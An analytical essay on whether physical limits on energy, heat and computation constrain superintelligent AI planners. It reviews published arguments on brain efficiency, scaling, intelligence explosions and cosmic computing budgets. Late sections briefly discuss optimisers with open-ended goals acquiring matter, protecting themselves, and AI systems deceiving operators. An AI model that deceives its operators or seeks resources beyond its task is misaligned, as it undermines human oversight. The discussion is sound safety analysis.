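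These limits apply to forecasts, but a planner can often control a chaotic system that it can't forecast. Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, a simple formula that turns each number between 0 and 1 into the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

With r at 3.7825, the sequence is chaotic, and small errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. If x is exactly 0.7356, it stays there, but the slightest error drives it away. The simulated controller measured x at every step and adjusted r slightly whenever x was close to that point. This held x nearby for 100 steps, and the chaos returned as soon as the controller was switched off.

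At that average rate of growth, keeping x within a given range requires measuring it about 1.5 times more precisely than the width of that range, which takes about 0.59 bits of information per step, or 59 bits over 100 steps. Forecasting x to within the same range 100 steps ahead would also take 59 extra bits, but the planner would need all of them in its first measurement, which would have to be about 6 × 10¹⁷ times more precise than the range. The controller could use an ordinary sensor because it spreads its measurements over time. In the simulations, a controller whose sensor rounded its readings came close to the theoretical limit, while one whose sensor added random noise did worse.

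Control of this kind requires a way to influence the system, and nobody can influence the weather on a large scale. A planner can still decide later. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a day next month can look at the sky that morning. A ship's captain can set off with a rough forecast and change course around storms as they appear. A builder can also put a roof on a stadium, which keeps out the rain without a forecast.

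A planner can rely on waiting and correcting its course only if it can still act when the information arrives. A farmer who must decide in spring what to harvest in August can't wait to see August's weather, but can plant a crop that tolerates both drought and rain.

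## Arguments that physical limits rule out superintelligent planners

Several researchers have argued that limits on energy, heat or hardware will stop machines from far surpassing people. Some conclude that superintelligence is out of reach, while others conclude only that machines will improve slowly or at great expense.

### Stiefel and Coggan's energy estimate

Stiefel and Coggan estimate the power a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers.

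| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one human brain | 12 W | Estimates of the brain's energy use |
| Power chips need to do a brain's work, relative to the brain | 2.7 × 10¹³ | A supercomputer simulating mouse brain tissue |
| Number of brains to match | 8 × 10⁹ | World population |
| Margin of superiority | 3 | A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours |

The machine would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2% of the Sun's output. If it had to beat only one person, it would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

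The second number comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue down to the level of molecules. Simulating 10 million neurons for one second of biological time took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours, or about 7.8 × 10⁹ joules. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating a second of human thought would take 7.8 × 10¹³ joules. The brain uses 12 joules in that time, which makes it 6.5 × 10¹² times more efficient. Stiefel and Coggan's figure is four times higher because they mistakenly divide 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts to get 9 × 10⁸ instead of 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting this still leaves the one-person machine at nearly 200 times US capacity.

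This result depends almost entirely on the comparison between chips and brains. If chips were as efficient as brains, the same equation would give 290 gigawatts, less than a quarter of US generating capacity, for a machine that does three times as much thinking as all of humanity.

The simulation is a poor measure of how much computation thinking requires. It ran at 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for eight hours, which scales up to 4 × 10²³ FLOP for each second of human thought. Lloyd and Reilly's count of neuron and synapse firings was between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ a second, at least 400,000 times lower. Most of the simulation's arithmetic went into reproducing the biology, just as simulating the physics of every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than doing the addition itself.

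If a brain's work takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, AI chips from early 2025 could do it on 100 watts to 100 kilowatts. A machine three times as capable as one person would then need at most 300 kilowatts, but one three times as capable as everyone alive combined would still need between 2 and 2,000 times US generating capacity. With a more realistic figure for chips, the conclusion therefore also depends on how many brains the machine has to outperform.

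The published version of Stiefel and Coggan's paper counts the brains of all 8 billion people, which is hard to justify. Their preprint counted only 8 million, on the grounds that about 1% of people plan and coordinate human activity and spend a tenth of their lives doing so. With that number and the lowest estimate of the brain's work, the machine would need 2.4 gigawatts, about twice what Colossus 2 uses. The published version also corrects a tenfold error in the simulation's running time, and its final answer is 100 times the preprint's.

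Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation. They allow for a thousandfold reduction from leaving out biological detail, but reject larger reductions because they consider clever algorithms "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable and therefore not truly intelligent". This comes close to defining intelligence as requiring a lot of computation. A planner that finds good plans with less computation can still carry them out, whether or not we call it intelligent.

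They appeal to the thermodynamics of computation, but their equation contains no thermodynamic limit. If each FLOP erases 10 to 1,000 bits, the Landauer limit would allow even the full molecular simulation to run in real time on 12 kilowatts to 1.2 megawatts. Their calculation shows that one way of building a mind would require enormous resources on early-2020s hardware. They suggest that machines made of organic molecules might succeed.

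A later paper, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026), says AI is already "hitting the wall of exponential energy use", citing an energy cost of about $700,000 a day to run ChatGPT 3.5. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy a steady 290 megawatts, so the figure probably includes hardware and other costs. Either way, a company can choose to pay that much, so the figure doesn't show that AI is reaching a limit.

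### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

A comment on *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, assumes that a human-level AI would need 20 kilowatts. At that rate, the world's electricity could run about 250 million such AIs. Stiefel and Coggan's figure for matching the computing of one brain is 16 billion times higher than the comment's 20 kilowatts.

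The prize was for checking an argument by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell criticises the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for saying that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit on efficiency. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could become about a million times more efficient after machines match the brain, and an AI that designed its own hardware might make those gains quickly. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues instead that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. Matching the brain would then use up most of the available improvement, and later progress would be slower.

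DaemonicSigil (2023) replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Cannell had mixed up physical limits with engineering ones. The table compares their estimates in electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules).

| Task | Cannell's estimate for conventional hardware | DaemonicSigil's thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit reliably | about 1 eV | 0.02 eV |
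| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers | about 6,000 eV | less than 0.32 eV |
| Moving one bit a millimetre | about 1,000,000 eV | none |

Cannell says a bit needs an energy barrier of about 1 eV to work reliably. DaemonicSigil accepts that the barrier must be high but points out that the machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The 2012 bead experiment supports this, because erasing a bit released heat close to the Landauer limit even though the barrier was much higher. But the erasure had to be very slow, and Cannell answers that conventional computers lose the whole barrier energy every time they switch.

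Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies a signal by the strength of a connection, using a flow of charged particles whose number varies at random. In a flow of N particles the variation is about √N, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 eV each, they take about 6,500 eV. Cannell also cites measurements that put the average synapse at about five bits, which would take only about 1,000 particles, but he argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy.

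DaemonicSigil replies that physics does not require analogue multiplication. A digital circuit takes in 16 bits, and erasing all of them requires at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. Cannell calls this nonsense because it leaves out the wires and intermediate steps of any multiplier that engineers know how to build. He estimates that at 8 bits, a real digital multiplier uses about as much energy as an analogue one. A circuit could achieve the 0.32 eV figure only by undoing its intermediate steps instead of erasing them.

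Cannell models a wire as a row of one-nanometre segments, each of which loses at least one bit's worth of energy when a signal passes. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring that carries about ten bits per second, so he estimates that this wiring needs at least about one watt. In support of his model, he points out that it matches the energy used by real wires on chips.

How well Cannell's model matches real wires depends on the voltage. Charging a wire releases ½CV² of heat, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. For a typical millimetre of chip wire at one volt, this is 10⁻¹³ joules, in line with the model. At a tenth of a volt it is 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about a tenth of the model's minimum, and the signal would still be about 700 times stronger than the thermal noise in the wire. So the model doesn't give a physical minimum even for ordinary metal wires, although ordinary transistors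 work badly at such low voltages.

DaemonicSigil goes further and says that moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Light signals and superconducting wires come close to this in practice. Cannell considers superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future and light too bulky for short connections, because its wavelength is about 1,000 times longer than an electron's.

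These differences explain almost all of the gap between Cannell's and Yudkowsky's estimates. Cannell calculates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second. Adding a watt for wiring brings the total to within about a factor of ten of the 10 watts he says the brain uses. If each multiplication takes 0.32 eV and wiring needs no energy, the minimum is 5 to 50 millionths of a watt. The brain's 10 watts is then 200,000 to 2 million times the minimum, which is close to Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude.

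In the comments under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, his case depends on a forecast that engineers won't soon make reversible circuits, optical connections or superconducting wires practical on a large scale. The forecast may be right, but it doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) says he is disputing the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days. He does not argue that superintelligence is impossible, and he expects mostly smooth but transformative progress until the late 2040s. The hardware argument alone does not rule out a sudden jump, because a better algorithm can get more from the same chips. Cannell thinks the brain's software is efficient too, but calls his argument for that "softer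 and less quantitative".

A limit on efficiency also doesn't limit total computation, since a machine can use more power than a brain. By Cannell's scaling, a machine as efficient as a brain but a million times faster would use about 10 megawatts. Colossus 2 has enough power for more than 120 such machines. A machine like this the size of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the Sun, so designers would have to spread it out, and the longer wires would use more energy. Still, even if the brain runs at the limit of efficiency, that doesn't put an upper limit on intelligence. If Cannell is right about conventional hardware, machines will gain less from better chips and will have to rely more on software and electricity.

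### Dettmers's case against further scaling

Moving data may use more energy than calculating with it. Cannell estimates that running a brain-sized network on a 2021 graphics processor (GPU, the main type of AI chip) would take 300 kilowatts just to fetch its connection strengths from memory 100 times a second. Moving data is also central to *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), a post by Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods that let AI models run with less memory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

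Dettmers doesn't dismiss current AI. A month later he wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the post's text from his dictation. His argument against AGI and superintelligence has four main steps:

1. Computers have to bring distant data together, and this gets harder as memory grows.
2. Each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources.
3. Better GPUs used to offset that growth, but their performance for the money peaked around 2018. Since then they have relied on one-off gains such as faster memory and less precise numbers.
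4. With those gains nearly used up, scaling has one or two years left, and a superintelligence would face the same obstacles when it tried to improve itself.

The first step has a basis in physics, but Dettmers overstates it when he says the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay in a plain wire grows that way because longer wires have both more resistance and more capacitance. Chip designers avoid this by adding amplifiers along the wire, which makes the delay proportional to distance. The energy needed is proportional to distance with or without amplifiers.

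The second step of the argument is a generalisation from experience, and exhaustive search is a good example of it. It implies that progress will be slow but will continue. If each advance takes ten times as much computing as the last, the recent growth of the largest data centres would still allow one about every two years.

Dettmers's claim about GPUs is partly right. Chip designers have gone from 16-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and since a number needs at least one bit, they can halve the precision only twice more. But by NVIDIA's own figures, a site full of its 2026 Vera Rubin systems would perform about six times as many FLOP per second as Colossus 2 does now on the same power. If the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, the rest of the design accounts for about three. These figures measure performance for a given amount of power, so they don't directly refute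 a claim about performance per dollar, but they do count against the claim that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully.

AI models have kept improving too. Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5 in planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues. One set of tests can't show whether he is right, and his deadline for scaling falls between December 2026 and December 2027. He expects progress to take ever more resources, so the continued growth of data centres isn't evidence against him. Whether the gains stay worth the money is a better test of his view.

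*Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* quotes an earlier forecast by Dettmers that computers would reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years" and fall far short of human processing power. In FirstMark's podcast discussion *The End of GPU Scaling*, the computer scientist Dan Fu replied to Dettmers that companies could still make fuller use of the GPUs they already have.

Dettmers also applies a limit on brains to machines. He argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to supply two larger brains, and that digital computers are close to "the same limits". But digestion doesn't limit computers, and the Colossus 2 data center already has enough power for 60 million human brains. Chips also still use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. He calls the transformer, the network design behind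 most language models, "close to physically optimal", but gives no supporting calculation.

Part of his conclusion follows from his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to have little effect because training data from the physical world costs too much to collect. Under his definition, a planner that could only work through a screen would not count as AGI, however well it directed people and existing machines. His argument supports a prediction of higher costs and perhaps slower growth. Even if all his hardware forecasts came true, they would show only that one route had become too expensive, and a cheaper method of training or planning could change that.

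### Walsh and Yampolskiy on fundamental limits

The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a more modest case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), with six arguments against a "technological singularity", in which a machine improves itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

One of Walsh's arguments is that physics limits any thinking machine. Nothing can travel faster than light, nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly, and nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Walsh grants that these limits probably leave much more room for electronic machines than biology and chemistry leave for brains. Light travels about three million times faster than the fastest nerve signals. And although a planner can't predict when a single atom will decay, it can rely on the average decay rate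 of a gram of material, as people do.

Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have less obvious limits. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. The estimate is based on a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, so it is weak evidence about machines that can add memory. Walsh doesn't identify a similar limit for machines. He says there is no reason to think that human intelligence is either close to such a limit or far below it.

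The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy made similar arguments in 2015, citing Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd. But in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he replies that the limits may be too distant to affect what we see, and that a machine could improve enormously before reaching them. This fits the figures for the limits on speed, memory and heat.

His other replies are weaker. He says that physical constants may change over time and that experiments have shown this for some of them, but physicists haven't established that any fundamental constant changes. He also says that quantum computers would avoid most limits from computational complexity, but for unstructured search they would only double the depth a planner can search, and no known quantum method makes planning easy in general.

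The two also disagree about diminishing returns, which could limit a planner long before physics does. Walsh imagines a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. If its intelligence starts at 1, it grows as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ..., which never gets past 2. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ..., in which the improvements also shrink but the total grows without limit.

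Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns don't have to end in a ceiling, but his series grows slowly. Its sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. At one improvement a day, that would be 34 years and about 750,000 years. Such growth would never become explosive, even with no physical limit. But if a total of 10 were enough to out-plan every human, the machine would still reach it in 34 years.

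## Arguments about how much room AI has to grow

Other researchers use the same limits to argue that AI could improve enormously. If AI systems take over designing AI, each generation could help build a better one, and progress could become very fast, a process called an intelligence explosion. The gap between today's machines and the physical limits then seems to show how far such an explosion could go.

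Forethought estimates how much room AI has to grow in terms of effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a tenth of the FLOP, effective compute has grown tenfold on the same chips. The estimate has four terms.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 (range 9 to 15) | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses about how much better than people a learner could be |
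| Better chips | 6 | The Landauer limit and a rough guess at erasures per FLOP |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | The sunlight reaching the Earth and a guess at AI's share of electricity |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | 9 more | The Sun's output |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish explosions by how many of these feedback loops they involve. They estimate that better software alone would give 12 orders of magnitude of growth, and that adding better chips would raise this to 18. Building more chips as well would bring the total to 23 with energy from Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. Of those 32, 20 come from extra FLOP and 12 from using each FLOP better.

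### Which terms come from physics

The estimated room for improvement is largest in software, where the estimate also depends least on physics. Forethought puts a lifetime of human learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It expected training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, to take 10²⁹ FLOP. If a FLOP in GPT-6 is as useful as a FLOP in a brain, AI training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

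That gap depends on how we count a brain's operations. If we treat Lloyd and Reilly's counts as FLOP, the gap could be anywhere from about two to eight orders of magnitude. The training figure also looks high for 2026. Colossus 2 would need 13 months at full speed to perform 10²⁹ FLOP, while a 100-day run at 40% of full speed would perform about 10²⁸. Using 10²⁸ would reduce the gap from five orders of magnitude to four.

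Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is far from ideal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their study material could be much better, and evolution had to build brains out of living cells. These numbers come from the post *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, whose author says in the comments that he asked various people to guess the size of the gains. He calls the results "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be much wider.

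Physics guarantees only that there is some limit to how good software can get. A machine with m bits of memory can hold at most 2ᵐ different programs, so for any given test one of them must do at least as well as all the others, but nobody knows how good that program would be.

The term for chip efficiency has a firmer basis and has hardly changed. By NVIDIA's figures, a site full of 2026 Vera Rubin systems gets about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Forethought assumed 10¹³, so more than six orders of magnitude of room for improvement remain.

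Forethought estimates how much AI's energy use on Earth could grow by multiplying two factors. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share might grow a hundredfold. Solar power might increase the energy the economy captures 3,000-fold. The first factor is a judgement about what people would give up for AI, and it shrinks as AI's share grows. The Colossus 2 data center alone could now draw nearly 0.04% of the world's electricity.

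The factor of 3,000 is physically possible but extreme. Multiplying today's electricity generation by 3,000 gives about 10¹⁶ watts. To produce that much, solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight falling on them would have to cover almost twice the Earth's land area. Even at 80% efficiency, they would cover nearly half the land.

The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so collectors surrounding the Sun could capture roughly a billion times (nine orders of magnitude) more than collectors on Earth. This estimate comes from geometry and does not show whether anyone could engineer such collectors.

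### Why ten times more effective compute need not mean ten times more ability

Effective compute is an input, and the return on it depends on the task. A chess planner that checks every possibility could search fewer than eight moves deeper with 12 more orders of magnitude, and about 21 moves deeper with all 32. For a company that needs to answer ten times as many customer emails, ten times the effective compute may be worth ten times as much.

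There is also no agreed scale for judging whether one AI system is ten times as able as another. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses chess ratings to illustrate this. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore improves at a steady rate when measured by rating, and exponentially when measured by odds. Both descriptions are correct, so the shape of an AI progress curve depends partly on the measure used.

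Some measures can even reach infinity without a dramatic change in a system's abilities. If a system stops making mistakes on some type of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100%. Forethought applies this point to the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The horizon has grown at least exponentially in recent years. If it became infinite, a system would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

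Even unlimited effective compute might not help much with work that is hard to grade. Recent AI systems have improved largely by training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. A planner trained this way could become very good at proofs but remain mediocre at diplomacy, because no program can reliably score a negotiating strategy.

### Why the distance to a limit doesn't set the speed

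A ceiling twelve orders of magnitude away is about 40 doublings away, but the time needed to reach it depends on whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each one takes 10% less time than the last, because better AI speeds up research, all 40 take just under ten years. If each takes 10% more time, because good ideas get harder to find, they take more than 440 years.

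Economists model the growth of AI capability with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the level of capability, k is a constant and r describes the returns to further research. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the equation A reaches infinity on a definite date. r is lower because the easiest discoveries come first and because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts.

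Forethought points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems come in generations. Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time needed to produce each generation shrinks towards zero. In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, computers take over the work of making computers faster. Their speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and becomes infinite after four years. Real generations can't become that short, because training a model and manufacturing a chip both take time. But if every generation took three months and multiplied effective compute by ten, software would still reach Forethought's ceiling in three years.

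Present hardware trends are slower. At the 40% annual improvement in chip efficiency that Epoch AI reported in 2024, a gain of six orders of magnitude would take about 40 years. Computing capacity at the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. If better chips account for a factor of 1.4, more chips and more power account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. If AI's total electricity use grew 2.3-fold a year, it would rise from 0.1–0.3% of the electricity the world now generates to all of it in seven or eight years. The time needed to build power stations, transmission lines and chip factories would slow growth long before then, unless AI also learned to build them much faster.

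Software can improve without new power stations, but researchers still have to test their ideas, and testing uses computers. If a tenth of a research project's time goes on experiments that can't run any faster, even infinitely fast thinkers can speed the project up by at most ten times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion, but concludes there is a good chance it would slow one only in its late stages. Better researchers might, for example, learn as much from smaller experiments. The disagreement is about how far they could take this, and physical limits don't resolve it.

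Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls it plausible that automated AI research would quickly surpass human experts, but questions whether a shortage of highly skilled workers is the main constraint on other technology. This matters most for the chip and energy terms, because increasing them requires mines, factories and construction as well as good designs.

An intelligence explosion could also stop at a lower ceiling, because the lowest limit that AI can't find a way around would end it. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, and the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible software. Forethought adds that training data may contain too little about skills people find hard to put into words.

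### How much the reachable universe could compute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom looked beyond the Solar System in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on LessWrong, reprints. The expansion of the universe is accelerating and carries distant galaxies out of reach, so even probes travelling close to the speed of light could get to only a limited number of stars. Pablo (2022), in a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's range as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. With round numbers and the upper figure, the calculation goes like this:

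1. Collectors around a star like the Sun capture about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
2. Computers near the Landauer limit at room temperature turn that into about 10⁴⁷ operations per second, if each operation erases one bit.
3. With 10²⁰ stars, the total is 10⁶⁷ operations per second.
4. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, or 30 billion years, which brings the total to 10⁸⁵ operations.

*Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one of the book's chapters, equates this with 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. That allows each mind about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for 100 years, so the number of lives depends on the earlier, uncertain estimate of how many operations a brain performs.

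Bostrom considers his total a lower bound, because it leaves out reversible computing, colder computers and energy sources such as dark matter. Other estimates are lower. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* counts 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars but only 10⁴² operations per second for each, which comes to 4 × 10⁸⁰ operations over the same 30 billion years, 25,000 times fewer than Bostrom's figure. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that alien civilisations may already be spreading towards us, which would reduce humanity's share.

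In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated an upper limit on computation. They assumed that the expansion of the universe is accelerating because of a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes. Each observer then has a horizon, and anything beyond it recedes too fast for its light ever to reach them.

If someone sent machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light to convert the matter they met into radiation and beam it home, the radiation could return only from within half the distance to the horizon. That region has an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, and the expansion of space stretches the returning light, leaving it with an average of an eighth of its energy. The collector would therefore receive 1/64 of the energy in the matter now inside the horizon. Krauss and Starkman put the energy received at about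 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Allowing for the matter that currently slows the expansion would roughly double this figure.

The horizon also has a temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and no computer can get colder than that without using energy for refrigeration. At that temperature, 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules would be enough to erase 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

This is 35 orders of magnitude more than Bostrom's total. Cooling the computers from 300 kelvin to the temperature of the horizon accounts for 32 of them, and converting matter entirely into energy instead of collecting starlight accounts for the other three.

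Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years. Starting from a single bit and doubling every 18 months, it does take about 600 years to reach their limit of 10¹²⁰. A machine that started at the speed of Colossus 2, perhaps 10²⁶ operations per second, and doubled its speed every 18 months would reach that limit in about 430 years, or about 170 if it doubled every seven months.

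However, the calculation assumes that processing each bit uses kT ln 2 of energy, so a reversible computer could do more with the same energy. The result also depends on the assumption about empty space. If the acceleration increases over time, the limit is much stricter, and it is better to compute early because the horizon gets warmer.

### The proposal to wait for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, a civilisation could do more computation by saving its energy for later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that this might explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have gathered their resources long ago and gone dormant until the universe cools.

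The radiation left over from the Big Bang now has a temperature of about 3 kelvin. In 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to the temperature of the cosmological horizon, and a joule will be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By then, the mass of the Earth could power more computation than the observable universe could now.

A civilisation could not get the full gain, because its own activity would warm it. A civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies that used only one watt would settle at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, far above the horizon's temperature. Running close to the lowest temperature would allow about 10¹¹⁵ erasures, but the heat from each one would take 100 quadrillion years to escape. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. Below that, cooling no longer reduces errors much, because quantum effects cause most of them. At that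 temperature, a supercluster's matter would provide enough energy for about 10⁹³ erasures.

Waiting also makes sense only for a planner that barely discounts the future. If a planner values each year's computing 1% less than the previous year's, a 10³⁰-fold gain justifies waiting at most about 6,900 years. To justify waiting 1.4 trillion years, the annual discount must be below five billionths of a percent. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilisation would face few dangers and could switch itself off while it waited, so the delay would seem to take no time.

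Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argued in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the proposal rests on a thermodynamic mistake. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else. The background radiation can absorb that entropy, but so can any two objects at different temperatures.

If a litre of water at 80 °C exchanges heat with a litre at 20 °C until both reach 50 °C, their total energy stays the same but their total entropy rises by about 36 joules per kelvin. That increase is normally wasted, but with a perfect engine between them, the water could instead absorb the entropy of about 4 × 10²⁴ erased bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, so waiting for the radiation to cool wouldn't allow more bits to be erased.

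The universe is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets. A civilisation can use them now without reducing what it can compute later, provided that it keeps the entropy in matter it controls. Waiting for the background to cool helps only once everything the civilisation can reach is at one temperature, so that the only difference left is with the background. An object at 300 kelvin could then be used to erase about 1,000 times as many bits with the background at 0.003 kelvin as with the background at 3 kelvin.

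Even then, a civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated container and store entropy in it. It would need matter for the walls, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take control of matter now, including matter that seems useless. They warn that their model is simple and that a more realistic one might remove the reason to wait. But if they are right, advanced civilisations should be active, and dormancy doesn't explain why we haven't seen any.

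### When an optimiser would want more matter

All these limits apply per kilogram, per joule or per star. An optimiser that had reached the limit for one kilogram could still compute twice as much with two. If its goal were to calculate as many digits of π as possible, it would always have a use for more matter, and the limit on each kilogram would give it a reason to gather more. Sandberg and colleagues assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources". Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, argued that competition for computing resources between parts of a civilisation also makes them expand until they run into a limit.

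How much an optimiser gains from extra matter depends on its goal. According to Sandberg and colleagues' figures, probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10⁵² kilograms of matter, most of it dark matter, or about 4 × 10²⁷ times the mass of the Earth. An optimiser trying to produce as many digits or happy minds as possible might achieve about 4 × 10²⁷ times as much with that matter as with the Earth's mass alone. A planner that wanted only to search deeper in chess by checking every possibility would be able to look 18 moves further ahead.

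The extra matter also can't form one compact computer. Sandberg calculated that gravity would crush a solid ball of diamond more than about 9,800 kilometres in radius, or a little over twice the mass of the Earth. A larger machine has to be less dense or more spread out, which lengthens signal delays. The expansion of the universe eventually cuts off all contact with anything beyond the nearest supercluster. An optimiser that values local results, such as the happiness of the minds in each galaxy, can still gain from distant matter, but one that needs to combine everything into a single answer can't use most of it.

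Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 36 times as much mass as probes at 50%, and every year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach. An optimiser with an open-ended goal therefore has a reason to start soon, even if it has no preference for early results and plans to do most of its computing later.

If the goal is instead the first trillion digits of π, an ordinary computer can finish the job, and another kilogram of matter adds nothing once the digits are correct. The optimiser might still use some matter to check its answer. If each independent check misses an error one time in ten, nine checks would all miss it one time in a billion, and a tenth reduces that to one in ten billion. An optimiser with even a slight preference against acquiring matter would soon stop, while one whose only goal was certainty would keep adding checks.

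It might also want to protect itself. Sandberg and colleagues note that civilisations with bounded goals could be content to stay at home, but that this is risky if others are expanding.

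## Behaviour that physical limits leave open

A physical limit bears on a claim about an AI system's behaviour only if changing the limit could change whether the claim is true. For example, the ultimate laptop can't find a 256-bit key in a year by trying the keys one by one, but it could if physics let computers run 10²⁰ times faster. No such change would affect the claim that an AI system will try to deceive its operators. The same is true of many other claims about safety, because they concern what a system aims at or how little it needs to cause harm.

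### Goals

Physical limits cap how much a planner can compute, whatever its goal. A chess program scores positions and chooses the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the same program plays to lose. It needs the same memory, and each operation takes the same time and releases the same heat.

The heat from a chip also reveals almost nothing about what the chip is computing. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives the energy use of an AI chip as about 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is hundreds of millions of times the Landauer limit for one bit, and nearly all of it is lost to electrical resistance. Engineers could reduce this loss by several orders of magnitude, and training would still produce the same network.

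In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general idea the orthogonality thesis: with few exceptions, a system could have any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. One of the exceptions he allows is that a very complex goal won't fit in the memory of a very simple machine. This hardly matters for advanced AI, because a long book describing what people value would take up about 10⁷ bits, and a kilogram of ordinary matter could hold 10²⁵.

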